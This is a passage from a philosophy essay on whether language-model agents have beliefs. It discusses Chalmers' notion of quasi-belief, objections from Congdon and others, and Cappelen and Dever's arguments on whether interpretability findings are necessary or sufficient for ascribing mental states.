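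Whether AI agents can have beliefs at all may depend little on the choice of theory. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers theories that require increasing amounts of internal structure, from dispositionalism, on which believing is being disposed to act in certain ways, to representationalism. It concludes that, on almost all of these theories, agents built on language models can have beliefs and desires. The theories can still disagree about a particular case, such as whether the server agent believes that this backup is complete.

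### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers avoids choosing between these theories by introducing the term "quasi-belief". A system quasi-believes something if its behavior can be interpreted as that of a system that believes it. Interpretationists would define belief itself this way, but Chalmers leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a real belief. An engineer can therefore ask whether the server agent quasi-believes that the backup is complete, and use the answer to predict what it will delete, without deciding whether the agent has real beliefs.

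Quasi-beliefs are easy to have. Chalmers points out that even a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, quasi-believes that an apartment has a certain shape if it has a map of it. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that interpretationism ascribes too many mental states to AI systems. Part of the answer is that ascribing many quasi-beliefs is harmless as long as nobody treats them as proof of a mind. But showing that a model has a quasi-belief doesn't settle whether it has an actual belief, and Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, argues that we will eventually need to know which it has. *From cacophony to hierarchy* similarly treats quasi-beliefs as a starting point for people who think that something more than behavior matters.

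Congdon also doubts that the term is useful for states that a single prompt can reverse, as when a user tells a helpful assistant to act as a villain. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls this approach the robustness strategy, because it tries to weaken the case for ascribing mental states to models by showing that their humanlike behavior is not robust. The villain example is not very convincing, because a human actor would also say different things on request, and we would interpret the actor as pretending. If the model dropped the role when asked and acted on its earlier claims again, its behavior would support the same interpretation. Chalmers allows that models lack quasi-beliefs in areas where they are too inconsistent, but thinks they are consistent enough elsewhere for us to ascribe many.

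It also matters which system the quasi-belief belongs to. Chalmers ascribes it to an entity tied to a conversation thread, not to the model as a whole. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that it is plausible that the characters in such conversations have minds. They are replying to Jonathan Birch's objection that several models may help produce a single character. If a different model takes over halfway through, it continues from the same text but may not have the same kinds of activations. Researchers looking for the character's beliefs would then have to consider the earlier text as well as the current model's internal states.

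A different objection is that "quasi-" hides how alien models are. A quasi-belief sounds close to a human belief, so people may expect it to have the usual consequences. A model may match those expectations in familiar situations and then behave in ways no human believer would. On this view, it would be better to record which of the usual consequences of belief hold in each context. The obvious reply is that "quasi-" only sets aside the question of whether the belief is real, and doesn't mean "almost".

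The reply is right about the definition, but it is reasonable to worry about how people will use the word. It would be defensible to say that the model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome quasi-believed the tower was there, but this would leave out the most interesting part, that the effect depended on the phrasing. "Quasi-belief" is convenient for quick communication, but a list of what the model got right and wrong is more useful for predicting what it will do in a new situation.

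### Are internal findings necessary or sufficient?

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, see no need for the prefix. They argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, starting from ordinary observations, such as that it understands and answers questions. They also argue that finding an internal representation through mechanistic interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for showing that a model has a mental state.

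Cappelen and Dever's argument against necessity starts with grammar. Linguists explain speech by complex rules that speakers are not aware of following. In the thought experiment, these rules are stored in a part of the brain called the Chomsky module, but people don't use it when they speak. They produce sentences with shortcuts, such as changing a few words in a sentence they remember, and the module occasionally checks the results and corrects the shortcuts. A scan taken during speech would show only the shortcuts, but Cappelen and Dever think the speaker is still following the rules. The corrections could even come from outside the speaker's head, from a linguist or the wider community. By the same reasoning, a model might be applying a rule of logic even if researchers could not find the steps inside it.

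This is more persuasive for long-established rules than for new beliefs. The server agent's belief about the backup is only minutes old, so neither its training nor a community of speakers could have supplied it. If the agent's actions depend on the log's contents, its activations or the text available to it must carry that information. Cappelen and Dever are right that researchers may fail to find it with current tools, and that a failed search is weak evidence that the belief is absent. But their example does not show that such a belief could exist without anything carrying its content.

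Cappelen and Dever use an imagined case to show that internal findings are not sufficient. Researchers studying a network that recognizes animals find the image that activates one unit most strongly, decide that it looks like a dog's snout, and conclude that the network identifies dogs partly by their snouts. Cappelen and Dever object that the image is only an arrangement of pixels. The researchers supplied the description "snout", but the unit represents snouts only if something about the network itself makes it do so.

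This objection works well against naming a unit after whatever activates it, but less well against experiments that also test what the network does with the unit. In the Othello experiments, the network's moves suited the altered board, which supported the researchers' description of its internal state. Cappelen and Dever give the example of a pattern of neurons shaped like Argentina that is active whenever you think of Aristotle. Nobody should conclude from the shape that you are thinking about Argentina. An experiment could support that judgment, because suppressing the pattern might disrupt your thoughts about Aristotle but should not affect your thoughts about Argentina.

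Such experiments still depend on the philosophical assumption that how a system uses a state helps determine what the state represents. Cappelen and Dever accept that internal findings might support conclusions about thought when combined with further argument of this kind. Their own observations need similar argument, since a skeptic would say that ChatGPT produced a suitable reply, not that it understood the question.
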